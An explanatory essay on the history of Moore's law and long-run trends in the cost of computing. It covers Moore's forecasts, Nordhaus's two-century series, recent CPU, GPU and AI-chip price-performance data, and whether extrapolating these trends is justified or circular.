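# Whether exponential progress in computing can be extrapolated over many orders of magnitude

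## Moore's law and the argument for extrapolating it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an economical computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put that interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. The law is the best-known part of a broader trend in which the cost of a fixed amount of computation, adjusted for inflation, has fallen roughly exponentially for decades. Forecasters often extrapolate this trend, but whether they can justifiably do so over many more orders of magnitude is disputed, because each past stretch of progress relied on inventions that did not exist when it began.

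### Doublings and orders of magnitude

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period of equal length. If it starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years, meaning it doubles every T years, it is N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years.

On a linear axis, exponential growth looks flat for a long while and then shoots upward, and it is hard to see whether the rate has changed. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains beside Moore's original graph, and a change of rate appears as a bend. Errors also look small on a logarithmic axis, so a point slightly off the line may be wrong by a factor of two.

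An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so nine orders of magnitude (a factor of a billion) take about 30 doublings.

| Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years at a 1-year doubling | Years at 18 months | Years at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

A small change in the assumed doubling time therefore makes a very large difference to the predicted number of transistors. Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade journal, started from 50 transistors in 1965 and calculated how many an economical processor should hold in 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's actual processors that year held between 125 million and 592 million, which implies an average doubling time of roughly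 20 to 22 months.

### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore what would happen to semiconductor components over the next ten years. Integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon, were expensive, and the military was their main buyer. Moore wanted to persuade other customers that the circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics.

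Moore's reasoning started from the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, and a defective chip is scrap. The cost per component therefore falls and then rises as components are added. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put the number of components that minimized this cost at about 50, reported that it had roughly doubled each year, and extrapolated the trend to 65,000 components in 1975.

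The data were few. Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five points. The first, as Moore (2006), in *Moore’s Law at 40*, recalled, was a single transistor of 1959, and the last was a device with about 60 components that Fairchild had in the laboratory but had not yet put on sale. (Sixteen yearly doublings from one component in 1959 give 65,536, which is presumably where the 65,000 comes from.)

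Moore supported his extrapolation with engineering arguments as well as the past trend. He checked that existing manufacturing tolerances would let 65,000 components fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and he argued that better yields required engineering effort but no fundamental research. He therefore thought that the means to fulfil his prediction were largely available already.

At a conference in 1964, two other insiders had also guessed at what the industry would achieve. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer (the disc of silicon from which makers cut chips), and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the whole industry would produce 750 million gates a year. Moore found Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. By his account four decades later, the industry achieved Knowles's figure and far exceeded Haggerty's.

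Moore's own forecast was close. By his count, his most complex chip of 1975 was a memory with about 32,000 components, roughly 530 times the 60 of 1965. That is about nine doublings, and he had forecast ten. Moore gave the same score in a conversation transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005). The fit is a little less tidy than it looks, because Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, as Mollick (2006) points out. Moore later explained that he could find no products from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. His line therefore describes the most complex chips the industry could make and sell, and a graph of ordinary chips would have dipped in the middle.

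In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of squeezing unused space out of the layout. The working parts already lay side by side in the newest memories, called charge-coupled devices, so Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

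The slowdown came immediately. Moore had predicted a delay because he knew that Intel was preparing more charge-coupled memories, which would have sustained the old pace for a while. Then engineers found that stray radiation from the chips' own packaging corrupted the stored data, and the products never reached the market. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore blamed "too much visibility" into the near future. He also noted that the actual slope matched the two surviving factors better than it matched his rounded two years. Those factors, 20 and 32, multiply to 640, or 9.3 doublings in 16 years, which is one every 21 months. In the 2005 conversation, he said the industry had in fact doubled every 21 months.

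Moore correctly predicted that growth would slow because he knew that one source of progress was exhausted, but his knowledge of upcoming products led him to the wrong date. Ignoring the technical argument would have been much worse. Twenty more years of yearly doubling from 32,000 components gives about 34 billion by 1995, about 500 times more than the roughly 64 million on the largest memory chip that Moore expected that year.

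The popular figure of 18 months has a different origin. Dave House, an Intel manager, said at the 2005 event that the company's marketing had promised that performance would double every 18 months, because transistor counts doubled every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. People then applied the figure to transistor counts. Microprocessor Report had suggested a year earlier that someone split the difference between 12 and 24 months, but House was describing his own work, and Moore agreed with him on stage. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), Moore said that he "never said 18 months".

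### Three quantities under one name

Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Intel's *Press Kit* partly retains this cost condition, describing a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Without the condition, the law becomes a claim about the largest chip anyone can build, which is easier to satisfy because a manufacturer can always make a bigger, more expensive chip.

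Cost per transistor is related to the number of components on a chip but changes at a different rate. Moore observed in 2006 that finished silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. If the price per area is constant, cost per transistor falls only as fast as density rises, and enlarging the chip adds components without making any of them cheaper. His 1975 figures fit this. Larger chips account for a factor of 20 in the 65,000-fold rise in components, which leaves about 3,200 for density, and in the same paper he put the fall in cost per function at "several thousand-fold". By 1995 a memory chip with over four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. Moore put the total fall at about ten-million-fold, which over 35 years is a halving every 18 months. That matches the popular figure, though people don't usually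 quote it for cost.

The cost of computation also depends on how fast the transistors switch, how much useful work the design gets out of them, and what the electricity, memory and rest of the machine cost. For decades, shrinking transistors helped with most of this at once, because smaller transistors ran faster while drawing the same power per unit of chip area. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, failed in the mid-2000s. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* notes that performance then grew more slowly even as component counts kept rising. Conversely, Fortune (2024) held that computing still advances through specialised chips and better software even though transistor counts no longer double every two years.

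Some disagreements about whether Moore's law is dead probably arise because people use the name for different trends, such as growth in component counts and the falling cost of computation. In September 2022, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the law dead and Pat Gelsinger of Intel called it "alive and well". Estimating how much calculation a given budget will buy decades from now requires a forecast of the cost of computation, and a forecast of component counts is only part of that.

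### The argument and the reply to it

The case for extrapolating runs as follows.

1. The trend has held over many orders of magnitude.
2. It held although each step needed inventions that nobody had yet proved.
3. Therefore the fact that the next step needs unproven inventions is weak evidence that the trend will stop.

Component counts illustrate the first premise. They rose from a single transistor in 1959 to 592 million on Intel's largest processor in 2004, almost nine orders of magnitude in 45 years. But the doubling time roughly doubled during that period, so the premise holds only in the sense that growth was exponential both before and after a single change in rate. Mollick goes further and describes Moore's law as several different laws that replaced one another, each fitted to the industry of its time. For the cost of computation, the premise rests on separate measured series, some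 of which begin before the chip existed.

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from Moore. He said in 2005 that there always seemed to be a barrier about three generations of technology ahead, which receded as the industry approached it. According to Mollick, firms in the late 1970s expected that printing circuits with light would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some paid for expensive alternatives that they turned out not to need. In 1995 Moore saw no way for conventional optics to print lines narrower than 0.18 microns. He admitted that some in the industry had said the same about one micron, but he thought the materials posed a more basic problem this time. Ten years later manufacturers were still printing with light, and were introducing a process labelled 90 nanometres, which is half of 0.18 microns.

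An observation is evidence that progress will stop only to the extent that it is more common before progress stops than before it continues. If every generation of chips began with some essential step unproven, including all the generations that arrived on time, then an unproven step is normal and should barely change a forecast. This argument doesn't establish a rate of progress or an end date, and it leaves room for more specific doubts. Moore raised one in 1975, when he correctly argued that there was hardly any space left to save on chips, rather than that the next trick for saving space was unproven.

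Opponents argue that each point on the straight line stands for a problem that particular people solved, in optics one year and in materials or circuit design another. Solving one is little evidence that the next will be solved, and the line does not produce the next solution. Moore conceded to Scientific American that the smooth curve hides a great deal of hard engineering, and that advances his industry once made "relatively casually" had come to need teams of PhDs. Some trends within the industry have also failed to continue. Moore wrote in 1975 that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep doing so. A colleague later calculated that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. A few years after 2000, the industry's largest wafers measured 300 millimetres, about 12 inches.

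Components also cannot shrink forever, since they consist of atoms. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* describes a talk in which Moore said, "No physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever," though he added that none of the problems then in view was insurmountable. An exponential curve has no shoulder where growth starts to slow, as Microprocessor Report complained in 2004, so the past data don't show how near the plateau is. On this view, a long record shows that earlier problems were soluble, but a forecaster has to study the next problem itself to judge whether it is soluble too.

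Nothing guarantees the next step, and the numbered argument doesn't require a guarantee, because it concerns only how much weight one kind of doubt deserves. (Some critics make a different objection, that the argument is circular because it assumes the continuity it is meant to support.) The two positions differ on whether the separate achievements had a common cause that is still at work. The record is much better evidence about the next solution if competition and money reliably produced solutions whenever the old ones ran out than if the solutions merely happened to arrive. Even if competition and money were the cause, the record is a guide only for as long as they last.

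The people closest to the trend disagreed about its cause. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named Moore's law, said in 2005 that the law is really about people's belief in the future making it happen, because without that belief engineers would not put in the extra hours that progress requires. At the same event, Moore said he doubted that the industry would look very different if he had never drawn the curve.

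## The long-run record of computing cost and power

The longest series on the cost of computation starts in 1850, with clerks adding columns of figures by hand. Nordhaus (2007) built it in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* from the prices and performance of 253 devices. He sorted the technologies into seven stages: hand calculation, mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. The stages overlap, with his vacuum-tube machines dating from 1942 to 1961, his transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, and his microprocessors from 1971 onwards. Because he measured calculations rather than components, the series shows how fast computation was getting cheaper before chips existed.

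### Comparing a clerk with a computer

Nordhaus measured computer power as a multiple of the speed of hand calculation. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

Until the Second World War almost all commercial machines could only add, so he compared addition times. In 1909 Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column by hand and a minute and a half with its product. In Tokyo in 1946 an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator, averaging 75 seconds on the addition tests against 120. By that result, a champion on the abacus was about four and a half times as fast as hand calculation, but users with the lowest grade of Japanese licence were only about 10% faster. The measured speeds of early devices therefore depend a good deal on the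 operator.

For machines from the 1940s on, he drew on formulas that combine several features of a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec's version is:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The first bracket estimates how much information one operation handles. The second is the average time per operation if a program does seven additions for every multiplication. Kenneth Knight of RAND devised a similar formula that adds the time spent on input and output, and he calibrated it against the performance of real machines. Measurements of more recent computers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers time on each machine. The 2000 edition of the SPEC benchmark, which Nordhaus used for personal computers, includes a chess program, a compiler and a model of shallow water.

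Nordhaus then had to put all these scores on one scale. The VAX 11/780, a minicomputer that by convention performs one million instructions per second, is rated at about 150 million times the speed of hand calculation. A later machine that scores 1,000 times as high as the VAX is therefore rated at 150 billion times that speed. Errors can accumulate in this chain because a mistake at one link affects every later machine. As a check, he had a colleague time a 1.7 GHz Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula then put the Dell at 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The 15% gap is very small over more than eleven orders of magnitude, although the check covers only arithmetic.

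Growth rates over short periods are less certain. Two benchmarks run on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months in 1998 and 1999 showed performance per dollar improving by 27% and 46% a year. Between 1992 and 2002, his own index rose about 2.7 times as much as one of those benchmarks. That difference is less than half an order of magnitude, so it hardly affects a total of nine orders of magnitude, but it matters for the rate in a particular decade.

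He calculated costs by spreading each machine's price over its life, assuming a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding operating costs. The data before 1945 are crude. He found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

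By this estimate, the power of a machine rose by a factor of about 2 trillion between 1850 and 2006, and the cost of a calculation in constant dollars fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. The hours of work needed to pay for a calculation fell even more, by a factor of about 73 trillion, because wages also rose. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, 1.7 to 76 trillion. All of these changes are between 12 and 14 orders of magnitude.

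### The break in 1944

Almost all of that gain came after 1944. Nordhaus found that 1944 best divides the series into two trends, though the years on either side fit about as well. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk, and the cost of computation had been falling by less than 1% a year. Relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of the stored program then arrived within a few years of one another.

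Extrapolating the pre-war rate from that point would have predicted a fall in cost of about a fifth over 40 years, but by 1985 the cost had fallen about two-million-fold. The average of 19% a year that Nordhaus reports for 1850 to 2006 combines a century in which cost barely fell with six decades in which it fell much faster. The exponential trend that forecasters want to extend therefore covers about 60 years of his data.

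The trend began well before the integrated circuit and continued through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to microprocessors. This is the best evidence in the series that the trend can continue beyond any one technology. But the series has only a couple of such changes after the break, and Nordhaus remarks that the last three decades of progress took place within one basic design, the stored-program computer of 1946 running on descendants of Intel's first microprocessor. His median costs fell by about 3.1 orders of magnitude between the 1950s and the 1970s, and by about 6.6 between the 1970s and 2000–2006. So roughly two-thirds of the post-1950s fall came from improving a kind of device that already existed, though this took many inventions in materials, optics and circuit design.

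### Where nine orders of magnitude come from

The figure of nine orders of magnitude applies to the electronic era. In 2006 dollars, a standard amount of computing power cost about $0.76 on the median computer of the 1950s and $1.37 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the median computer of 2000–2006. The cost fell by a factor of 5.6 billion, or about 9.7 orders of magnitude.

The published table lists $76.40 for the 1950s, which must be a slip in the exponent. At that price, computation would have cost three times as much in the 1950s as in the 1940s, but the paper's growth table shows the cost falling by 39% a year between those decades. The published table also gives the cost in hours of labour. Dividing $0.76 by those hours gives a wage of about $11 an hour in 2006 money, which fits the decades on either side, while dividing $76.40 by them gives more than $1,000 an hour. Using the printed figure would give 11.7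 orders of magnitude.

Computation per dollar grew by 9.7 orders of magnitude in the 48 years from the mid-1950s to about 2003. That is about 32 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. The growth rates that Nordhaus fitted separately for each decade from 1955 to 2003 also add up to 9.7 orders of magnitude.

The median computer's power rose less than this, by a factor of about seven million, or 6.9 orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining three orders of magnitude came from the typical computer becoming cheaper as personal computers replaced mainframes. A buyer can also get more power by spending more, even if computation gets no cheaper. The fastest supercomputer of November 2006 was 4,700 times as fast as the fastest of June 1993, but Nordhaus calculated that a stock IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

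### How steady the decline was

Nordhaus states his rates in natural logarithms, so rates for successive years can be added. A logarithmic rate of 69% a year means the cost halves every year. Dividing a total by 2.3 converts it into orders of magnitude.

| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Halving time in years | Orders of magnitude per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 | 0.03 |
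| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1955–65 | 42% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| After 1995 | 61% | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The post-war rate varied by more than a factor of three. A forecaster in 1985 who extrapolated the latest rate of 22% a year would have predicted that the cost of computation would fall about 80-fold (1.9 orders of magnitude) by 2005. The fitted rates for those two decades give a fall of about 700,000-fold (5.9 orders of magnitude), so the forecast would have been too pessimistic by four orders of magnitude.

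A forecast based on a longer window would have been closer. The average rate from 1945 to 1985 was 36% a year, which gives 3.2 orders of magnitude over 20 years and still leaves an error of about 500-fold. A forecaster in 1985 would have had rougher numbers, because nobody had this series then and the 22% comes from a line that Nordhaus fitted two decades later, with the breaks fixed at the middle of each decade.

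Of these changes in rate, the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, the slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and the drop from 74% to 61% after 1995 could be noise. Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s happened or what caused it. On this evidence, a constant rate describes the six decades poorly, though the cost fell almost ninefold even in the slowest decade.

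### Other measures of the same decades

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run datasets, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's. Measured in instructions per second, performance per dollar has grown by an order of magnitude every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s. When performance is measured in floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point), the best-supported estimate is an order of magnitude every 7.7 years. Over 50 years, the faster rate amounts to nine or ten orders of magnitude, compared with six and a half at the slower rate.

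The agreement among the datasets is weaker evidence than it appears because they share sources. AI Impacts found that two of the four rest largely on Moravec's data. A third, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, uses a collection by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used for many of the machines in his 2007 paper. Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s followed by an acceleration, but because of the shared source this only partly confirms the pattern.

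Economists who price whole computers find much slower declines. They usually use hedonic indexes, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or disk space, and adjust a machine's price for the features it has. *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, a blog essay on these methods, cites an index by R. J. Gordon in which the quality-adjusted price of a mainframe fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983. The decade rates in the table above imply a fall of around 90,000-fold over the same years. The official US index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year from 1969 to 2004, while the price of computing power fell by 51% a year on Nordhaus's measure. Over those 35 years, the official index fell by three orders of magnitude and Nordhaus's measure by nearly eight.

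Much of the gap arises because the two measures cover different things. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop, and the case, disk drives and software had not become cheaper nearly as fast. As the blog essay points out, cost per operation ignores storage and the handling of input and output, which make up most of the cost of some systems. Hedonic indexes are the better guide to what a computer is worth to an office, while cost per operation is the better guide to how much arithmetic a budget will buy. But an improvement of nine orders of magnitude in cost per operation does not mean that everything else about computers has improved as much.

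### Slower progress since the mid-2000s

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this kind of measurement to 2022. They matched SPEC scores to the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers, and linked successive editions of the benchmark using machines with scores on both. Their rates are in base-10 logarithms, so their "19.5% a year" means 0.195 orders of magnitude a year, or 45% in Nordhaus's natural logarithms.

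They also priced graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers designed for video and which now do much of the computation for AI. The table compares their results, in orders of magnitude per decade, with Nordhaus's last period and the newest data on AI chips.

| What is priced | Period | Orders of magnitude per decade | Doubling time of performance per dollar, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computers | 1995–2006 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
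| CPUs | 2000–05 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| CPUs | 2005–15 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| CPUs | 2015–22 | 0.1 | 21 |
| GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2006–15 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2015–22 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The near-standstill for CPUs after 2015 is an average of four benchmarks with different trends. The cost of running many tasks at once kept falling, by 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude per decade. The cost of fast single-task floating-point performance rose, perhaps because AI raised demand for such processors and the pandemic disrupted supply. Without that benchmark, cost fell by an average of about 0.4 orders of magnitude per decade, halving in just under eight years.

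No data exist on how much computation people do on each kind of chip, so Coyle and Hampton tried three sets of weights for combining CPUs and GPUs. Depending on the weights, the combined rate of decline in cost for 2015–22 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude per decade. In their tables, the rate for all three combined indexes had already fallen by about half around 2005, from 1.9 or 2.0 orders of magnitude per decade to between 0.9 and 1.0, although their abstract says that the decline slowed after the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Several measures show the further slowdown after 2015. Performance-adjusted prices for computing power rented from Amazon fell fastest around late 2013 and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Using data from 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the price of the cheapest 32-bit performance was falling by an order of magnitude every 10 to 16 years, a range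 that includes the 12 years implied by Coyle and Hampton's later GPU rate.

A forecaster in 2006 would therefore have made the opposite mistake to one in 1985. Extrapolating 61% a year to 2022 gives an improvement of 4.2 orders of magnitude, but GPUs improved by only about 1.9 and CPUs by about 0.9. Chip prices and whole-computer prices aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain an error of more than two orders of magnitude.

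### AI chips since 2023

The newest figures show faster progress. The research organisation Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (Epoch AI, 2026), with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. A forecaster who fitted a trend just before the switch would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. But a longer comparison gives some support to the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works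 out at about 49% a year.

Coyle and Hampton's GPU series grew by only about 21% a year after 2015, partly because they counted 32-bit operations, whereas AI developers mostly use shorter, less precise numbers, which chips can process faster, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains. Epoch AI's database of AI hardware shows raw operations per second rising by about 20% a year, with further gains from reduced precision and from tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI. It also shows leading AI chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year.

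In the sales data, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so processing twice as many numbers of half the length does not raise a chip's measured performance. The performance figures are theoretical peaks and include specialised circuits, which buyers can use only for suitable work. The prices exclude the server, and for Google's and Amazon's chips they are closer to production cost than to a market price.

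Over 20 years, performance per dollar rises by 1.7 orders of magnitude at 21% a year, 2.3 at 30% and 3.5 at 49%. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of more than 60, although all three rates describe recent progress on broadly similar chips. The higher rates are more relevant to AI workloads, while the 32-bit rate is a better guide for scientific programs that need that precision.

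The largest AI systems are growing at a different rate from any of these. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 1.4-fold a year from cheaper computation, with the rest coming from higher spending.

### Transistors per chip

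Transistor counts have grown more steadily than the cost of computation has fallen. Intel's largest processor of 2004 had 592 million transistors. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin, a GPU with 336 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026). That is just over nine doublings in 22 years, or one every 2.4 years.

The transistor count depends on what qualifies as a chip. Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each as large as the manufacturer can print, according to PC Gamer. The count per piece of silicon has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2004. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists a separate record for each type of chip, including 184 billion transistors for a commercial microprocessor, 4 trillion for a Cerebras processor made from a whole wafer, and 5.3 trillion for a flash memory module.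 None of these counts includes Moore's original cost condition.

For AI hardware, transistor counts and performance grew at similar rates for some years. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured 16-bit performance per chip and attributed the growth partly to rising transistor counts. The latest generation, Rubin, has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, which has 208 billion according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026), but Nvidia advertises five times the performance on 4-bit numbers. If the claim holds up in use, most of the improvement came from how the designers used the transistors.

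Moore's law, a forecast of transistor counts, has been an unreliable guide to computing performance, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 performance grew 18% a year faster than the law would indicate, taking it to mean a doubling every 18 months. Coyle and Hampton used an easier standard, a doubling every two years, and found that CPU performance from 1998 onwards fell short of it in every period.

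## Whether the argument is circular

Nordhaus found that computers improved faster than Moore's law predicts, while Coyle and Hampton found that processors improved more slowly. Their findings differ partly because they took the law to mean different things. Because the law is so loosely defined, people can complain that the case for extrapolating it is circular. They may mean that past progress is the only reason given for expecting more, that enthusiasts restate the law whenever it fails, that enthusiasts noticed the trend only because it happened to be straight, or that the industry deliberately kept pace with the trend. These charges need separate answers, and some are much more damaging than others.

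### Trusting the trend because it has continued

Some defenders of the trend come close to arguing in a circle. Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of Mentor Graphics, expects the cost of a switch to keep falling because manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience. He writes that how they do this doesn't matter, only that "we inevitably do since we always have" (reprinted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). If past success is his only reason, he is assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is what he needs to show.

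David Hume raised this problem about all reasoning from experience in the eighteenth century. Someone who defends such reasoning by pointing out that it has worked so far is using it again. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume, but his problem undermines predictions of a slowdown as much as predictions of progress. A sceptic who expects the next generation of chips to fail because the materials are near their limits is also assuming that those materials will behave as they did in past experiments.

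A successful prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted to known data, because anyone can draw a smooth curve through five known points. Moore fitted his curve to the chips of 1959 to 1965 and forecast that the most complex chip of 1975 would have 65,000 components. By his own count it had 32,000, so he was off by a factor of two. The forecast could easily have failed by much more. If the industry had kept adding components at the average rate of those first six years, about ten a year, the 1975 chip would have had only about 160, and a straight-line forecast would have been off by a factor of 200. This is strong evidence of exponential growth between those dates, and it isn't circular, because Moore made his forecast before the 1975 chips existed.

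But a successful prediction can't show when the growth will end. Suppose one person believes that the cost of computation will keep falling, and another believes that it will fall until 2035 and then stop. Every measurement so far fits both beliefs equally well. Most people sensibly prefer the first because nothing singles out 2035, but that preference rests on a judgement about causes.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how far a past record alone can support a forecast. The rule assumes that every decade has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any data, all values of that chance are equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m decades all succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computation fell at least fivefold in each of the six decades after 1945, so the rule gives a probability of 7/8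 for one more such decade and 7/10 for three in a row.

The fivefold threshold is arbitrary, though. If a decade counts as a success only when cost falls tenfold, 1975 to 1985 narrowly fails, and the probability of three more successes in a row drops from 70% to 47%. Only the definition of success has changed, and it is easy to choose that definition after seeing the data.

### Redefining the law until it fits

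Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) argued that no end to the law was in sight because it had never been true. He thought the law had become popular partly because people could choose both the interpretation and the data. His history of it contains at least four doubling times, which imply very different amounts of growth over forty years.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth over 40 years |
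|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1.1 trillion-fold |
| Popular version from the 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | 107 million-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 1 million-fold |
| Industry roadmap of 2001, near-term forecast | Transistors on a microprocessor | 3 years | 10,000-fold |

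A one-year doubling time gives 40 doublings in forty years, and a three-year doubling time gives 13.3. The results differ by a factor of 2^26.7, which is about 100 million, or eight orders of magnitude. As Tuomi puts it, a buyer would need 100 million chips at the slower rate to get as many transistors as one chip holds at the faster rate. The three-year doubling time comes from the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a consensus forecast by experts from around the world. The same document defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months.

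The quantity that Moore's law describes has changed along with the rate. Tuomi distinguishes three extensions of the law, first from transistors to a chip's processing power, then to the power of a whole computer, and then to the price of that power. Each adds factors that Moore never counted, such as memory, software and competition between sellers. Moore himself observed that people had attached his name to everything that changes exponentially, and joked that "if Gore invented the Internet, I invented the exponential".

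Some enthusiasts see this flexibility as a strength. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the writer Kevin Kelly notes that the industry moved from counting components to counting transistors to counting transistors per dollar. When one curve flattens, he argues, people start to care about something else and plot that, so the law, once redefined, "will never end". Buyers do change what they want. In Kelly's example, digital camera makers competed on pixel count until customers had enough pixels and began to ask for better pictures in low light. But if any rising curve can be called Moore's law, no observation could count against the law, and so none can support it. Knowing that a different quantity is now improving also doesn't help someone who needs to know what a billion times more computation will cost.

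Tuomi's criticism of the name is persuasive, but he goes too far when he says that the trends themselves had little empirical support. He tests the law on Intel's processors, which went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. The popular version of the law, doubling every 18 months, would have given about 1.5 billion, 35 times the actual number. Moore's 1975 version, doubling every two years, would have given 52 million, only a quarter too many. So Tuomi's figures refute the popular version but fit Moore's rather well over 29 years.

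The fit is worse in between. Tuomi finds that the transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. By 1997 the count was too low by a factor of about 2.5. It then returned to the trend, largely because Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor, which made the processor a different kind of object from the earlier ones. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a new version a couple of months later had 19 million because memory had been added.

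He also tests the version about price, but makes an arithmetic error. He cites an estimate that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year until 1994 and 41% a year until 1999. He converts these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concludes that the price of computing never halved every 18 months. But those are the doubling times of a quantity that *grows* at these rates. A price that *falls* at these rates halves in 42, 20 and 16 months. By this estimate, the 18-month version was about right for desktops in the 1990s but greatly overstated how fast their price fell in the 13 years before.

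Even so, Tuomi is right that the rate was never constant and that the estimate depends on the method. Ariel Pakes, another economist he cites, estimated that personal computer prices fell by only 17% a year between 1995 and 2000, which is a halving every 45 months.

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who disputed Tuomi's conclusions in 2003, bases his own case on calculations per second per $1,000, a measure that applies to very different machines. According to The Technium, he traced it from the start of the twentieth century through electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and found exponential growth throughout. This is a good answer to the charge of redefinition, because the measure stays the same while the technology changes. The early part of the curve is doubtful, because Nordhaus measured much the same thing and found that the cost of computing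 fell by less than 1% a year until the 1940s. Kurzweil and Nordhaus agree that from then on a fixed measure improved roughly exponentially across several technologies.

### Choosing the trend afterwards

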